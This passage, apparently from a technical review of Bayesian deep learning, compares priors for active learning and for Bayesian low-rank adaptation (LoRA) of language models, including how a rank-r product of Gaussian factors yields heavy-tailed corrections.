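Active learning with the BNN worked poorly on one tabular dataset with five classes and at most 1,600 labels. The BNN averaged 32% accuracy over the rounds when it selected examples by epistemic uncertainty, while an ordinary network with randomly selected examples averaged 88%. The BNN was probably a poor classifier as well as a poor selector, because the prior can outweigh the data when there are so few labels. Raina and Schmah found the opposite with small training sets, perhaps partly because their penalty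 was weaker.

Neither study isolates the effect of a heavy-tailed prior, so the mixed detection results for the Laplace and Student-t priors remain the more direct evidence about it.

### Priors for fine-tuning language models

Large language models are too big for a full posterior over their weights, so most Bayesian work on them concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

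$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has 65,536 parameters. A zero-mean prior on the correction favours weights close to the pretrained ones, much like the ImageNet prior in the *probly* benchmark.

Gaussian priors are the norm here too. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes Laplace LoRA, which puts an isotropic Gaussian prior on the entries of $A$ and $B$ and fits a Gaussian posterior around the fine-tuned solution. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) placed the distribution over a smaller space, with only as many dimensions as the LoRA rank. This needed only about 1,000 extra parameters and let them use a model four times the size of those in earlier work.

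A Gaussian prior on the factors is not a Gaussian prior on the correction. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show that if every factor entry is $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the rank is $r$, each entry of $BA$ has variance $r\sigma^4$ and kurtosis

$$3 + \frac{6}{r}$$

Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. At rank 2 the kurtosis is 6, and each entry has exactly a Laplace distribution. At rank 16 it is 3.4, so the tails are nearly Gaussian. Many Bayesian LoRA experiments have therefore unintentionally used mildly heavy-tailed priors. The entries are uncorrelated but not independent, because entries in the same row or column share factors and tend to be large together.

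These tails may not matter much. In Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' approximation for small corrections, the mean and variance of the network's outputs under the prior depend only on $r\sigma^4$, and the kurtosis affects only finer details. They use this to choose the scale before any fine-tuning. If two training examples affect the weights in similar ways, the pretrained model's errors on them should be correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the wider the prior should be. With the language model RoBERTa-large, the chosen scale gave better NLL and calibration than MAP or the usual Bayesian way of choosing it, but its OOD detection was only competitive.

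Some recent methods do use explicitly non-Gaussian priors, mainly to learn the rank during training. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives each of the $r$ components of the correction a random switch that is on with a fixed prior probability. *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts Gamma priors with a shape parameter below 1 on the strengths of the components. With shape 0.1 and mean 1, for example, about 53% of the strengths fall below 0.01, while a few are large. Duan and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and robustness than earlier Bayesian LoRA methods. But their approximate posterior also depends on the input, so the gain may not come from the Gamma prior.

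Other work changes different parts of the model:

- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses a Gaussian-process prior and a more flexible posterior.
- *C-LoRA* (2025) makes the distribution of the LoRA weights depend on the input.
- Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, makes only the routing random in a model with three billion parameters, where a small router sends each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks. This improved calibration and OOD detection.
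- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns heavy tails in the sampler's noise, which is a different matter from heavy tails in the prior.

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run a controlled comparison of Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and horseshoe priors on LoRA weights. Such a comparison would need to match the variance of the whole LoRA update across priors, not just that of its factors, because the rank itself changes the tails of the update's distribution.
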